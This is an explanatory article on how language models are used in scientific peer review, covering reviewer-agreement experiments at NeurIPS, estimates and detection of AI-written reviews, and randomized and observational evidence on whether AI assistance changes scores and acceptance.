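# Language models in peer review and scientific self-correction

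## How science checks its own work, and where language models came in

Peer review is the assessment of research by other experts in the same field, usually before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. Scientists' other checks on each other's work mostly come later, when they repeat an experiment, combine many studies into one account, or press a journal to correct or withdraw a paper. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, scientists have done a growing part of this checking with language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that can read a paper and write a review of it. Most of the evidence on this comes from machine-learning conferences, which often make their reviews public and run experiments on their own review process. There is less evidence from medicine, biology and physics.

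### From manuscript to accepted knowledge

Skipper (2021), in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*, describes how manuscripts are reviewed at *Nature*, the journal she edits. A staff editor reads the manuscript first and rejects it if the evidence does not support the claims. The editor sends the rest to two or three outside researchers (more if the paper spans several disciplines), chosen so that between them they can assess both the methods and the conclusions. They write reports, the authors revise, and the reviewers read the new version, sometimes raising new questions. The editor then decides whether to publish. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, counted the reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals and found 2.9 human reviews per paper, with about nine separate criticisms in each review.

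Reviewers advise editors, who decide what to publish. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), does not require journals to follow reviewers' recommendations or even to send a paper out for review. It also instructs reviewers to keep manuscripts confidential, so pasting one into a chatbot is a problem even when the resulting review is good.

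In computer science, conferences do much of what journals do in other fields. They review full papers on a single timetable and reject most of them. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, almost every paper in 2021 went to at least three reviewers, who scored it from 1 to 10 and stated their confidence. Authors had a week to reply. An area chair, the senior person who weighs a paper's reviews, then recommended a decision, and more senior chairs settled the doubtful cases. The conference accepted about a quarter of its 9,122 submissions.

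Checking continues after publication. Other researchers cite a paper if they find it useful, and a few try to replicate it, which means getting the same result again. If they find an error, the journal may print a correction or retract the paper, which means formally withdrawing it and leaving a notice in the record. ICMJE asks journals to give readers a way to criticise what they publish, and asks investigators to keep their data for at least ten years so that critics can examine it. In practice, these later checks depend on someone taking the trouble to do them. An older opinion piece, the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, complained that people in many areas of psychology dismissed failed replications.

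Grant panels apply a similar filter before the research is done. At NIH, the US government's main funder of medical research, the law requires at least three reviewers for each application. They describe its strengths and weaknesses, score it on each criterion and give it an overall score. A staff scientist picks the reviewers and leaves out anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a recent collaborator, according to Vanderbilt University School of Medicine. The panel may not discuss weak applications, because preliminary scores often determine which ones it discusses, according to the University of Arizona. Panel members score the applications again after discussion, and then an advisory council that includes members of the public does a second review.

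A systematic review checks a whole literature. Cochrane prepares such reviews for health care, and the *Introduction* to its handbook, by Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, defines a systematic review as an attempt to answer a specific question by collecting all the evidence that fits criteria fixed beforehand. Reviewers write their methods into a protocol before they start so that they don't pick studies as they go, which Cochrane names as the main source of bias in less formal summaries.

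### What several reviewers are for

Authors struggle to find faults in their own work because they want the result to be right and have usually stopped noticing the assumptions they started with. Reviewers should have no stake in the result, and journals ask them to declare any they do have, so they are freer to look for what is wrong. Each reviewer's expertise is limited, so editors ask several.

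In psychology, Donald Fiske and Louis Fogg compared independent reviews of the same manuscripts in *But the Reviewers Are Making Different Criticisms of My Paper!* (1990) and found that two reviewers usually shared no critical point. More recent figures from the natural sciences look similar, but they depend on how overlap is counted. Kim, Yoon and colleagues put the overlap between two human reviewers at 3.1%, but by another count in the same study, one human reviewer also made 25.8% of the points that another had raised. Overlap figures from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

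If two people review the same paper and find mostly different problems, there are probably more problems that neither found. Ecologists use roughly this reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how often they catch the same fish twice. The inference is loose, since some criticisms are mistaken and some are matters of taste, but it fits the results of experiments with planted flaws. At one machine-learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews caught the planted flaw.

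### How far two sets of reviewers agree

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014, its program chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions, picked at random, through two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) re-examined the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale without telling the committees, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

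| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee did not back | 49% | 51% |

(The 580 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews.)

The committees disagreed on 23% of papers in 2021. That rate is low partly because most papers are rejected, and most of the agreement was on papers that both committees rejected. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half.

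Each committee in 2021 accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If both had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), and the second would have rejected 77.3% of those the first accepted. Both rates were about a third lower for the real committees. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with three in common. That agreement was hardly better than chance.

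Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the chairs of the split papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the answers, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% did they concede that the other had been right. Some splits arose because one committee had found a wrong proof, a flawed method or a close earlier paper that the other had missed.

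Cortes and Lawrence traced the 2014 disagreements to the scores themselves. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

Here *f* is the quality that all reviewers of the paper see, *b* is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *ε* is the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. In a fit to about 6,000 scores, their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Conferences can correct for generosity, and about half of the remaining variance is opinion that the other reviewers do not share. That predicts a correlation of 0.50 between the average scores of two committees, and the observed correlation was 0.55.

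It is debatable whether all this counts as a failure. In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, the philosopher Carole Lee argues that experts can reasonably differ over how to interpret and apply the same criteria, and that low agreement alone does not show whether their differences are reasonable or arbitrary. Cortes and Lawrence make the related point that two committees that accepted papers by the length of their reference lists would agree very well and still be wrong. They checked review scores against citations, an imperfect measure of quality. Among the 414 papers accepted in 2014, scores had no correlation with later citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace to other venues, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

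Reviewer agreement is also low in theoretical physics, where one might expect it to be higher than in machine learning. Machine learning moves fast and has many junior reviewers, while a suitable reviewer in theoretical physics can often understand the entire paper. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality*, a study of the journal *SciPost Physics*, reports agreement between the first two reviewers of only 0.36 for originality, 0.39 for significance and 0.40 for rigour, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

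These figures matter for judging an AI reviewer, meaning any system that reviews a paper without a human writing the review. Researchers often test such a system by measuring how often its verdict matches the conference's. A second human committee matched the first on 77% of papers in 2021, so an AI reviewer at that level would do as well as people. But a program that rejected everything would also have scored about 77%. A match rate is therefore not very informative without the system's acceptance rate, and agreement far above the human level would need explaining. Both NeurIPS experiments predate ChatGPT, which makes them a rare record of how reviewers behaved before they had it.

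### The growth in submissions

Language models arrived when conferences were short of reviewers. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that submissions to ICML, a big machine-learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Submissions to CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, rose from 3,182 to 6,730 over the same years. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that submissions to AAAI, a general AI conference, roughly doubled in a single year to nearly 29,000 for the 2026 meeting, and that the organisers tripled the program committee to 28,000 people. Reviewers almost never get paid, and many are graduate students and postdocs.

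Language models may also be contributing to the growth, since they make papers quicker to write. Verma notes that the surge coincided with the models' improvement, which suggests a link but doesn't establish one.

It is less clear that growth has made reviewing worse. NeurIPS submissions rose more than fivefold between the two consistency experiments, yet the 2021 committees were no less consistent than those in 2014. The number of reviews per reviewer has not clearly risen either. NeurIPS 2014 had 1,474 reviewers and about 6,000 scores, or about four each. ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers, which at three reviews per paper also comes to about four each. But ICML now requires qualified authors to review if they want to submit, so its reviewers include many people who did not volunteer. The NeurIPS evidence also stops in 2021, before ICML submissions grew fastest.

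### What reviewers use language models for

Reviewers' use of AI ranges from correcting punctuation to using it instead of reading the paper. The most detailed breakdown of these uses comes from a survey that Kim, Deng and colleagues ran after ICML 2026. Of the reviewers who answered, 662 said they had used a language model, most often ChatGPT, followed by Claude and Gemini. The answers are self-reported, and winners of the conference's top reviewing award were over-represented, so the survey may make reviewers' conduct look better than it was.

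The most common use, reported by 73.8% of these 662, was having a model edit their own text for clarity, grammar or tone. The next most common was getting help with understanding: 66.5% used a model to clarify the paper's concepts or background, and 37.5% to look into related work. In both cases the reviewer can still do all the judging, but a reviewer who relies on a model's explanation will also pick up its misreadings.

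Drafting is harder to classify. ICML let some reviewers use models for polishing and understanding but not for judging. Among the 425 respondents who reported working under that rule, 22.8% had a model expand their notes into full text, and 16.2% had it draft an outline or parts of the review. Expanding a note that reads "weak baselines" into a paragraph explaining why the baselines are weak requires an argument, which the model may well supply. Other uses involve judgement more directly. In the same group, 40.7% had a model check technical correctness, 24.2% used one to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 14.8% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. All of these uses produce an LLM-assisted review, which is a review under a person's name that a language model partly or wholly wrote.

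The most extreme use is full delegation, where the reviewer gives the paper to a model and submits its output as the review. The ICML questionnaire did not list this as an option. Area chairs also use models while working toward a decision. Of the 72 who described their use, 45.8% had a model synthesise the reviewers' opinions.

Conferences and journals have also started to use models themselves. In one approach, people write the reviews and a model comments on them. ICLR, a third large machine-learning conference, tried this in 2025. According to Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, the experiment covered more than 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews.

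The other approach is the official AI review, which the venue generates and labels, so the area chair knows an AI wrote it, whereas only the reviewer knows this about a delegated review. AAAI attached one to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review for its 2026 conference, alongside the human reviews. The journal *TMLR* is deploying an AI reviewer only to assess whether a paper's claims are sound. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, is comparing several systems in 2026 and shows their reviews only to the authors, after they have replied to the human reviews.

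## How many reviews are written with language models

Official AI reviews are labeled and easy to count, but LLM-assisted reviews usually aren't labeled, so researchers have to estimate how many there are. Some track how vocabulary has changed across thousands of reviews. Others run each review through a detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, or ask reviewers whether they use language models. The estimates range from under a tenth to well over half, partly because some studies count sentences, some count reviews and some count people.

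### Estimating a share from word use

Some adjectives suddenly became common in reviews after ChatGPT's release. In reviews for ICLR 2024, a sentence was 34.7 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable". *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) used shifts like these to estimate how much review text a model had written or heavily rewritten.

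As a simplified example, suppose a word occurs in 1% of the sentences that people write and 21% of those that a model writes. If it occurs in 3% of the sentences in a new batch of reviews, the model probably wrote about a tenth of them, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%.

Liang and colleagues did this with all adjectives at once, leaving out technical terms. Their human text was ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022. For AI text, they gave a model papers to review, along with the conference's instructions to reviewers. They then counted how often each adjective occurs in the sentences of each set. From those frequencies they could calculate, for any sentence *x*, the probability *P(x)* that a person would produce its combination of adjectives and the probability *Q(x)* that a model would. If a model wrote a fraction α of a batch, the log-likelihood of the batch is

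$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \sum_{i} \log\big((1-\alpha)\,P(x_i) + \alpha\,Q(x_i)\big)$$

and the estimate is the α that makes this sum largest. Nobody has to settle who wrote a particular sentence, which a few adjectives would rarely reveal.

They tested the method on batches of reviews mixed to contain known shares of AI text. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for ICLR and NeurIPS and within 2.4 for CoRL, a robotics conference. Human reviews that ChatGPT had only proofread barely raised the estimate. Reviews that a model had expanded from a human outline counted as AI text, so the estimates include reviews by people who formed their own opinions and had ChatGPT write the paragraphs.

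In reviews from 2023, an estimated 10.6% of sentences at ICLR (up from 1.6% a year earlier), 9.1% at NeurIPS, 6.5% at CoRL and 16.9% at EMNLP were written with language models. Fifteen Nature-family journals showed no significant rise. It is hard to tell from these figures how many reviewers used a model, because 10.6% could mean that a tenth of them generated their whole review or that all of them used a model for a tenth of the text. Estimates were higher for reviews from the last three days before the deadline and from reviewers who stated low confidence. This is consistent with reviewers using models when they are short of time or unsure of the subject, but there could be other explanations.

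The estimate also depends on which model produced the reference text. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reused the method with reference text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and newer models may use different words more often. It also applied the method to single texts, classing any with an α above 0.15 as LLM-aided. This is riskier because a single review contains far fewer adjectives than all of a conference's reviews.

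### Classifying one review at a time

Many detectors are neural networks that developers train to tell texts by people from texts by models. Shen and Wang (2026) built a simple one in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*. They used reviews from 2021 as the human texts and had the model DeepSeek Reasoner write the others. They then ran the detector, without further training, on samples of reviews from each later year.

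At ICLR it flagged 2 of 1,937 reviews for 2022 and none of 1,887 for 2023, then 7% for 2024 and 20% for 2025. At *Nature Communications*, which covers all the natural sciences, it flagged 1 of 635 reviews from 2022 and 2023, 8 of 460 from 2024 and 50 of 406 (12%) from 2025. The steepest rise came between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. These figures are consistent with the earlier result for Nature-family journals, which was based on reviews from before 2024.

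The journal sample is small, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 16%. The detector was trained on text from one model and one prompt, so it may miss reviews written with other models. Its near-zero rates for 2022 and 2023 show only that it rarely flags human text.

The best-known figure comes from Pangram, a company that sells a detector. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran the reviews for ICLR 2026 through Pangram's EditLens model, which classifies each text as fully human-written, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, or fully AI-generated. EditLens labeled 15,899 reviews fully AI-generated, about 21% of the 76,139 reviews that ICLR (2026) counted for the year. It detected some AI involvement in more than half of the reviews.

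To see how often EditLens mislabels human text, Emi ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It classed about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully AI-generated. Errors this rare cannot explain 15,899 reviews unless people's own writing has changed a great deal since 2022. But this test does not measure how many AI-written reviews EditLens misses. A researcher's blog post, *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, mentions that some reviews that clearly came from a model went unflagged.

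Pangram gains commercially if its detector looks accurate and the problem looks large, so outside tests matter. The economists Jabarian and Imas ran one in 2025. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 human texts as AI-written and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of texts from four 2025 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

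Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, ran two freely downloadable detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on public reviews from several conferences and journals. Gusev set each detector's threshold to flag 1 in 1,000 of 110,080 reviews from before 2023, so they are equally strict on old human text. The table compares the ICLR results with the others. The word-use column shows percentages of sentences, and the other columns show percentages of reviews.

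| ICLR year | Word use | Detector trained on 2021 reviews | MELD | GigaCheck | Pangram, fully AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| 2024 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 | – |
| 2025 | – | 20.0 | 17.8 | 15.9 | – |
| 2026 | – | – | 44.6 | 16.5 | 21 |
| 2027 | – | – | 62.7 | 16.8 | – |

ICLR reviewers write their reviews in the autumn before the conference, so the last row covers autumn 2026. The detectors give roughly similar rates up to the 2025 conference. After that, MELD's rate more than triples while GigaCheck's hardly changes, so the two lead to different conclusions about whether AI use at ICLR is still growing.

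### Outside computer science

Gusev's figures for journals from 2024 to 2026 are lower than MELD's recent figures for ICLR. At the PLOS journals, which publish mostly biology and medicine, MELD flagged 31.4% of reviews and GigaCheck 22.9%. At *BMC Medicine* the figures were 16.9% and 12.9%, and at the geoscience publisher Copernicus they were 21.3% and 6.9%. Both detectors flagged the smallest share at the physics publisher SciPost, 11.5% and 3.1%.

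Gartenberg and colleagues, who edit the management journal *Organization Science*, give the fullest account of a single journal. They used Pangram to score 10,389 of its reviews from January 2021 to February 2026, with the period before ChatGPT as a baseline. Scores run from 0 to 100%, and they treated anything under 15% as little or no AI writing. By early 2026, more than 30% of reviews scored above 15%. The fastest-growing group scored between 30% and 70%, which suggests that most of these reviewers did not simply paste in a model's output. The data exclude the 21% of reviews uploaded as PDFs. Pangram gave the editors research credits and technical support.

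The editors also compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI text were much harder to read by standard formulas, and they focused more on theory and less on data. The editors found little evidence that such reviews affected whether a paper was rejected, but their estimate is compatible with a rejection rate anywhere from 9 percentage points lower to 15 points higher for a paper whose reviews were all AI-written than for one whose reviews were all human-written. They think editors probably ignored the AI-written reviews, but they did not test this.

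### What a false positive rate means at scale

A detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 500 of 50,000 human-written reviews. Reviewers for ICLR 2026 wrote about four reviews each, so 50,000 reviews would come from roughly 12,000 people. If the errors fell at random, about one reviewer in 25 would have at least one review wrongly flagged. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 for human text, which would produce about five false flags in the same 50,000 reviews.

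The chance that a given flag is wrong also depends on how common AI-written reviews are. Suppose a detector with a 1% false positive rate checks 50,000 human-written reviews and 12,500 AI-written ones, and catches all the AI-written ones. About 4% of its flags would be wrong. If there were only 500 AI-written reviews, half of its flags would be wrong. A detector that works well at a machine-learning conference could therefore be much less reliable at a journal where few reviewers use models.

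A detector's 1% error rate hardly matters for estimating the total number of AI-written reviews, since researchers can measure it on old reviews and subtract it, but it matters a lot to a reviewer whom a conference wants to punish. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on 788,984 AI-written reviews and the corresponding human ones, and concluded that AI text is difficult to identify in an individual review.

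Detectors may also repeatedly misclassify the same people's writing. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that earlier detectors were biased against writers of less dominant varieties of a language. Gartenberg and colleagues looked for this bias in Pangram and found little sign of it. Pangram gave low scores to almost all texts from before ChatGPT, wherever the authors were based.

### Why a flag does not separate polishing from delegation

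A detector works only from the finished text. If a reviewer writes a careful review and has a model smooth the English, the changes in wording and sentence patterns can make it look like a review that the model wrote from scratch. A reviewer who lets a model judge the paper and rewrites its verdict in their own words may leave nothing to detect.

Gusev measured how often the two detectors flag texts of known origin:

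| Text | MELD | GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews from before 2023 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Human reviews that a model polished | 39.5% | 7.7% |
| Reviews that a model rewrote from an outline of a person's points | 99.2% | 92.1% |
| Reviews that five models wrote from the paper alone | 100% | 65.6% |

Both detectors flag nearly all of the outline reviews, although every criticism in them came from a person. GigaCheck flags them more often than reviews that models wrote without any human input. So neither detector can show whether a person or a model judged the paper.

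MELD's 62.7% for ICLR 2027 could therefore mean that models wrote anywhere from about 38% to 63% of the reviews. The higher figure applies if nobody had a model polish their review, and the lower one if everyone who wrote their own review did (0.383 + 0.617 × 0.395 = 0.627). This range assumes that the test rates hold for real reviews, but they can't all hold, because no mix of the four kinds of text in the table would lead MELD to flag 62.7% and GigaCheck only 16.8%. If GigaCheck flagged 16.8%, MELD would flag at most about 49%. GigaCheck may miss text from newer models, or MELD may flag too much, which Gusev says would happen if its developers had trained it on some of the older reviews used to set the threshold.

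EditLens is meant to grade the degree of AI involvement in a text, using five classes. The check on 2022 reviews shows that it rarely mistakes human text for edited text, but doesn't measure how often it puts a heavily polished review in the "fully AI-generated" class. Pangram's ordinary score is also easy to misread. NeurIPS, which used it to scan a set of submitted papers in 2026, warned that a score of 100% means substantive AI use in many parts of a text, not that a model wrote all of it. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction on a set of 50,156 reviews they built with different mixtures of human and AI work, and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*.

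Emi argues that many of the flagged reviewers delegated the judging too, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores at ICLR 2026, and polishing a reviewer's English should not change the score. This is suggestive, but reviewers who use models may be more generous for other reasons, or may have received different papers. According to the blog post on the ICLR data, earlier analyses had found AI-generated reviews to be harsher than human ones.

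### What reviewers say they do

Surveys can detect uses that leave no trace in the text, such as asking a model to explain a method. In May and June 2025 the publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers around the world. Its summary, *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), reports that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. The share was 77% in China, 46% in Europe and 31% in North America, according to *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), a notice from NISO, a US standards body for publishing.

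IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, got a lower figure in 2025, when 32% of its survey respondents, all in the physical sciences, said they had used generative AI when reviewing. IOP contrasts this with 12% in a 2024 global survey by the publisher Wiley. The figures of 12%, 32% and 53% don't establish a rising trend, because the three publishers asked different people different questions. UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?* reports that the most common use in the IOP survey was editing for grammar and flow.

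These percentages count people, so someone who once had a model tidy a paragraph counts the same as someone who delegates every review. If 53% of reviewers have used AI, the share of reviews written by AI could still be much smaller. Surveys may also undercount AI use, because many journals and conferences restrict it and reviewers have a reason not to report it. Even so, 22.5% of the surveyed ICML 2026 reviewers working under a ban told Kim, Deng and colleagues that they had used a language model.

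## Whether language models change scores and decisions

Many reviewers now use language models, with or without permission, and this could affect which papers are accepted. The best evidence is a trial at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned which reviewers could use a model. For ICLR, researchers have compared LLM-assisted reviews with human reviews of the same papers, and another team ran a randomized trial of AI feedback to reviewers. All of this evidence comes from machine learning, because journals and conferences in other fields rarely attach numerical scores to their reviews.

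### The ICML 2026 trial

ICML banned language models from reviewing in 2025 and introduced two policies in 2026. The conservative policy keeps the ban, apart from incidental use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The permissive policy lets reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text. They may upload the paper if the provider does not train on it and keeps it only for a limited time. They may not ask the model for strengths and weaknesses, an outline, a draft or questions for the authors, and ICML's published examples also rule out asking for a summary. ICML suggests that reviewers reach a judgement and write down their main points without the model, then return to it for polishing.

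Authors could require the conservative policy, and they did so for 29% of the 23,918 main-track papers. Those who required it had to be willing to follow it when they reviewed other papers. Half of the reviewers said they would accept either policy.

Kim, Deng and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and moved a random tenth of them to the conservative one. All reviewers of the moved papers had to work without a language model. The remaining papers could have both reviewers who were allowed to use one and reviewers who were not.

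| | Moved to the ban | Kept under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written (from a sample) | 58.8% | 37.0% |

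Acceptance rates, scores and confidence were practically the same across ICML's policies. ICML had said that its chairs would compensate for any systematic difference in scores, but there was hardly any. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Length may explain part of the higher rating, since adjusting for it halved the difference. In an earlier NeurIPS experiment, people gave higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text.

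In the second comparison, Kim and colleagues took reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed models, and randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. On the 940 papers reviewed by at least one reviewer from each group, reviewers under the permissive policy scored 0.002 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Their reviews were 199 characters longer, and their confidence was the same. Area chairs rated the two groups' reviews equally, which casts some doubt on the small gain in quality in the first comparison.

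### How much the trial can rule out

The organisers randomized the policy, but they couldn't control whether reviewers followed it. In a sample of reviews from the randomized reviewers, Pangram classed 48.2% of those written under the ban as human-written, against 35.4% of those from the permissive group, and the rest as AI-generated or mixed. In the July 2026 survey, 22.5% of reviewers admitted to breaking the ban, a much higher share than the roughly 1.5% of reviews that ICML's hidden-phrase check had flagged. Of the reviewers in the permissive group, 91.5% said they had used a model, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy ruled out. Those who admitted to inappropriate use often blamed their workload, time pressure or uncertainty about what was allowed.

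So the trial compared a group in which many reviewers used models with a group in which somewhat more did. It measures the effect of a policy, and the effect of using a model could be much larger. Suppose that the policy changes scores only through reviews in which Pangram detects AI text. The policy raised the share of such reviews from 51.8% to 64.6%, so those 12.8 percentage points have to carry its whole effect on scores:

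$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{effect of the policy}}{0.646 - 0.518}$$

The interval for the policy's effect, −0.067 to 0.071, then becomes roughly −0.52 to 0.55 for the effect of using a language model. The comparison of reviewers therefore cannot rule out an effect of half a point in either direction, which is large on ICML's scale, where 3 is a weak reject and 4 a weak accept.

The comparison of papers gives a narrower range because it has many more papers and a wider gap in detected use (21.8 percentage points). Its means and standard deviations imply that the permissive policy changed a paper's average score by between −0.02 and 0.05. Dividing by the gap in use, 0.218, gives an effect of use between about −0.11 and 0.23.

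Both ranges are rough. Pangram checked only a sample of reviews, so the 12.8-point gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 19 points. At 7 points, the first range would widen to about ±1. The calculation also excludes uses that leave no trace in the text. The survey included those uses, and the gap in use there was 69 points, which would put the effect of the average use within about ±0.1. But the true gap among randomized reviewers was probably smaller, because reviewers under the ban had a reason not to admit to using a model and many respondents had chosen their own policy.

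The trial also can't measure the effect of reviewers who use a model whatever the rules are. Randomization should have put equal numbers of them in both groups, so their effect on scores cancels out. They may well be the people who delegate the most. NeurIPS is running an experiment in 2026 that gets closer to the effect of use by randomly assigning volunteers to review unaided, with free use of a model, or with a model in a more structured role.

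Among surveyed reviewers who had used a model, about 76% said it improved their reviews, about the same share said it saved time, and 57% said it made them more confident. The trial found no difference in confidence between the policies, but dilution makes that a weak test of the reported gain in confidence. One reviewer admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

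### Higher scores from LLM-assisted reviews

Observational studies can examine reviewers' actual use of LLMs, but they cannot randomize it. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, ran the detector GPTZero on the 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024 and estimated that at least 15.8% were LLM-assisted. They compared these with human reviews of the same papers, so differences between papers could not explain the result. The LLM-assisted reviews scored papers slightly higher, by 0.14 points on a scale of 1 to 10 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.19). When two reviews of a paper disagreed on the score and only one was LLM-assisted, the LLM-assisted review gave the higher score in 53.4% of cases.

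To test whether LLM-assisted reviews affected acceptance, they matched 2,580 papers that had exactly one such review with papers that had only human reviews and whose scores were otherwise the same. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an LLM-assisted review might be paired with one whose human reviewers gave it 6, 5 and 7. When several papers qualified, they chose the one with the most similar abstract and reviews. The acceptance rate was 3.1 percentage points higher for papers with an LLM-assisted review. Among borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, 73.6% of those with only human reviews were accepted, and the rate was 4.9 points higher for those with an LLM-assisted review.

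The result for acceptance is fragile. Only about a fifth of the matched pairs had a keyword in common, so many pairs were from different topics. Russo Latona and colleagues also calculated that the borderline result could lose statistical significance if a hidden factor made one paper in a pair more likely than the other to get the LLM-assisted review, by more than 52% to 48%. Such a factor is plausible, because Liang and colleagues found more AI text in late reviews and in those by less confident reviewers, and some kinds of paper may attract such reviewers more than others.

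The ICML trial is compatible with their result for scores. A difference of 0.14 on a scale of 1 to 10 corresponds to about 0.08 on a scale of 1 to 6, well inside both ranges above. The trial fits less well with their result for acceptance. ICML papers had about 3.8 reviews each, so a gap of 21.8 percentage points in detected use means the permissive policy added about 0.8 LLM-assisted reviews per paper. If each raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 points, the acceptance rate would have been about 2.6 points higher under the permissive policy. It was 0.5 points lower, and the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference is only about 1.7 points above zero. This is some evidence against an effect as large as the one at ICLR 2024, but it isn't decisive, because the gap in use is uncertain and reviewers had different models two years later.

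### Whether LLM-assisted reviews favour LLM-assisted papers

Authors use language models too, and there is some evidence that models prefer text written by models. If so, LLM-assisted reviews might favour LLM-assisted papers, meaning papers that a model partly wrote. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* tested this on more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. The average scores at ICLR 2024 and 2025 seem to support the suspicion:

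| | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews to both LLM-assisted papers and other papers, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for LLM-assisted papers. Adjusting for research area did not change this gap. The gap fell to 0.10 points (p = 0.058) when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, using only the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. They also sorted papers into four quality bands, using the score from one human review that they left out of the comparison. Within the bands, the gap ranged from −0.09 to 0.37 points and was never statistically significant. Among accepted papers it was 0.13 points, with an interval that included zero.

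The apparent favouritism of LLM-assisted reviews towards LLM-assisted papers seems to come mostly from the mix of papers. LLM-assisted reviews scored weak papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, whether or not the papers were LLM-assisted, and the gap disappeared for good papers. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest quality band and 2.2% of the strongest, so they were more likely to benefit from this leniency. A modest preference is still possible, because each band held only 29 to 173 LLM-assisted papers, and in a regression across different papers, those in the middle of the quality range still received an extra 0.5 points or so.

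After the controls, the remaining effect is leniency towards weak papers, which makes scores less useful for telling papers apart. This leniency was much stronger when GPT-4o reviewed papers without a human, giving nearly all of them a 6 or a 7. Area chairs may partly correct for it. At ICLR, 73.8% of LLM-assisted reviews agreed with the final decision, compared with 77.7% of human reviews. Among papers of middling quality, nearly all the LLM-assisted reviews that disagreed with the decision had recommended accepting a paper that the conference rejected.

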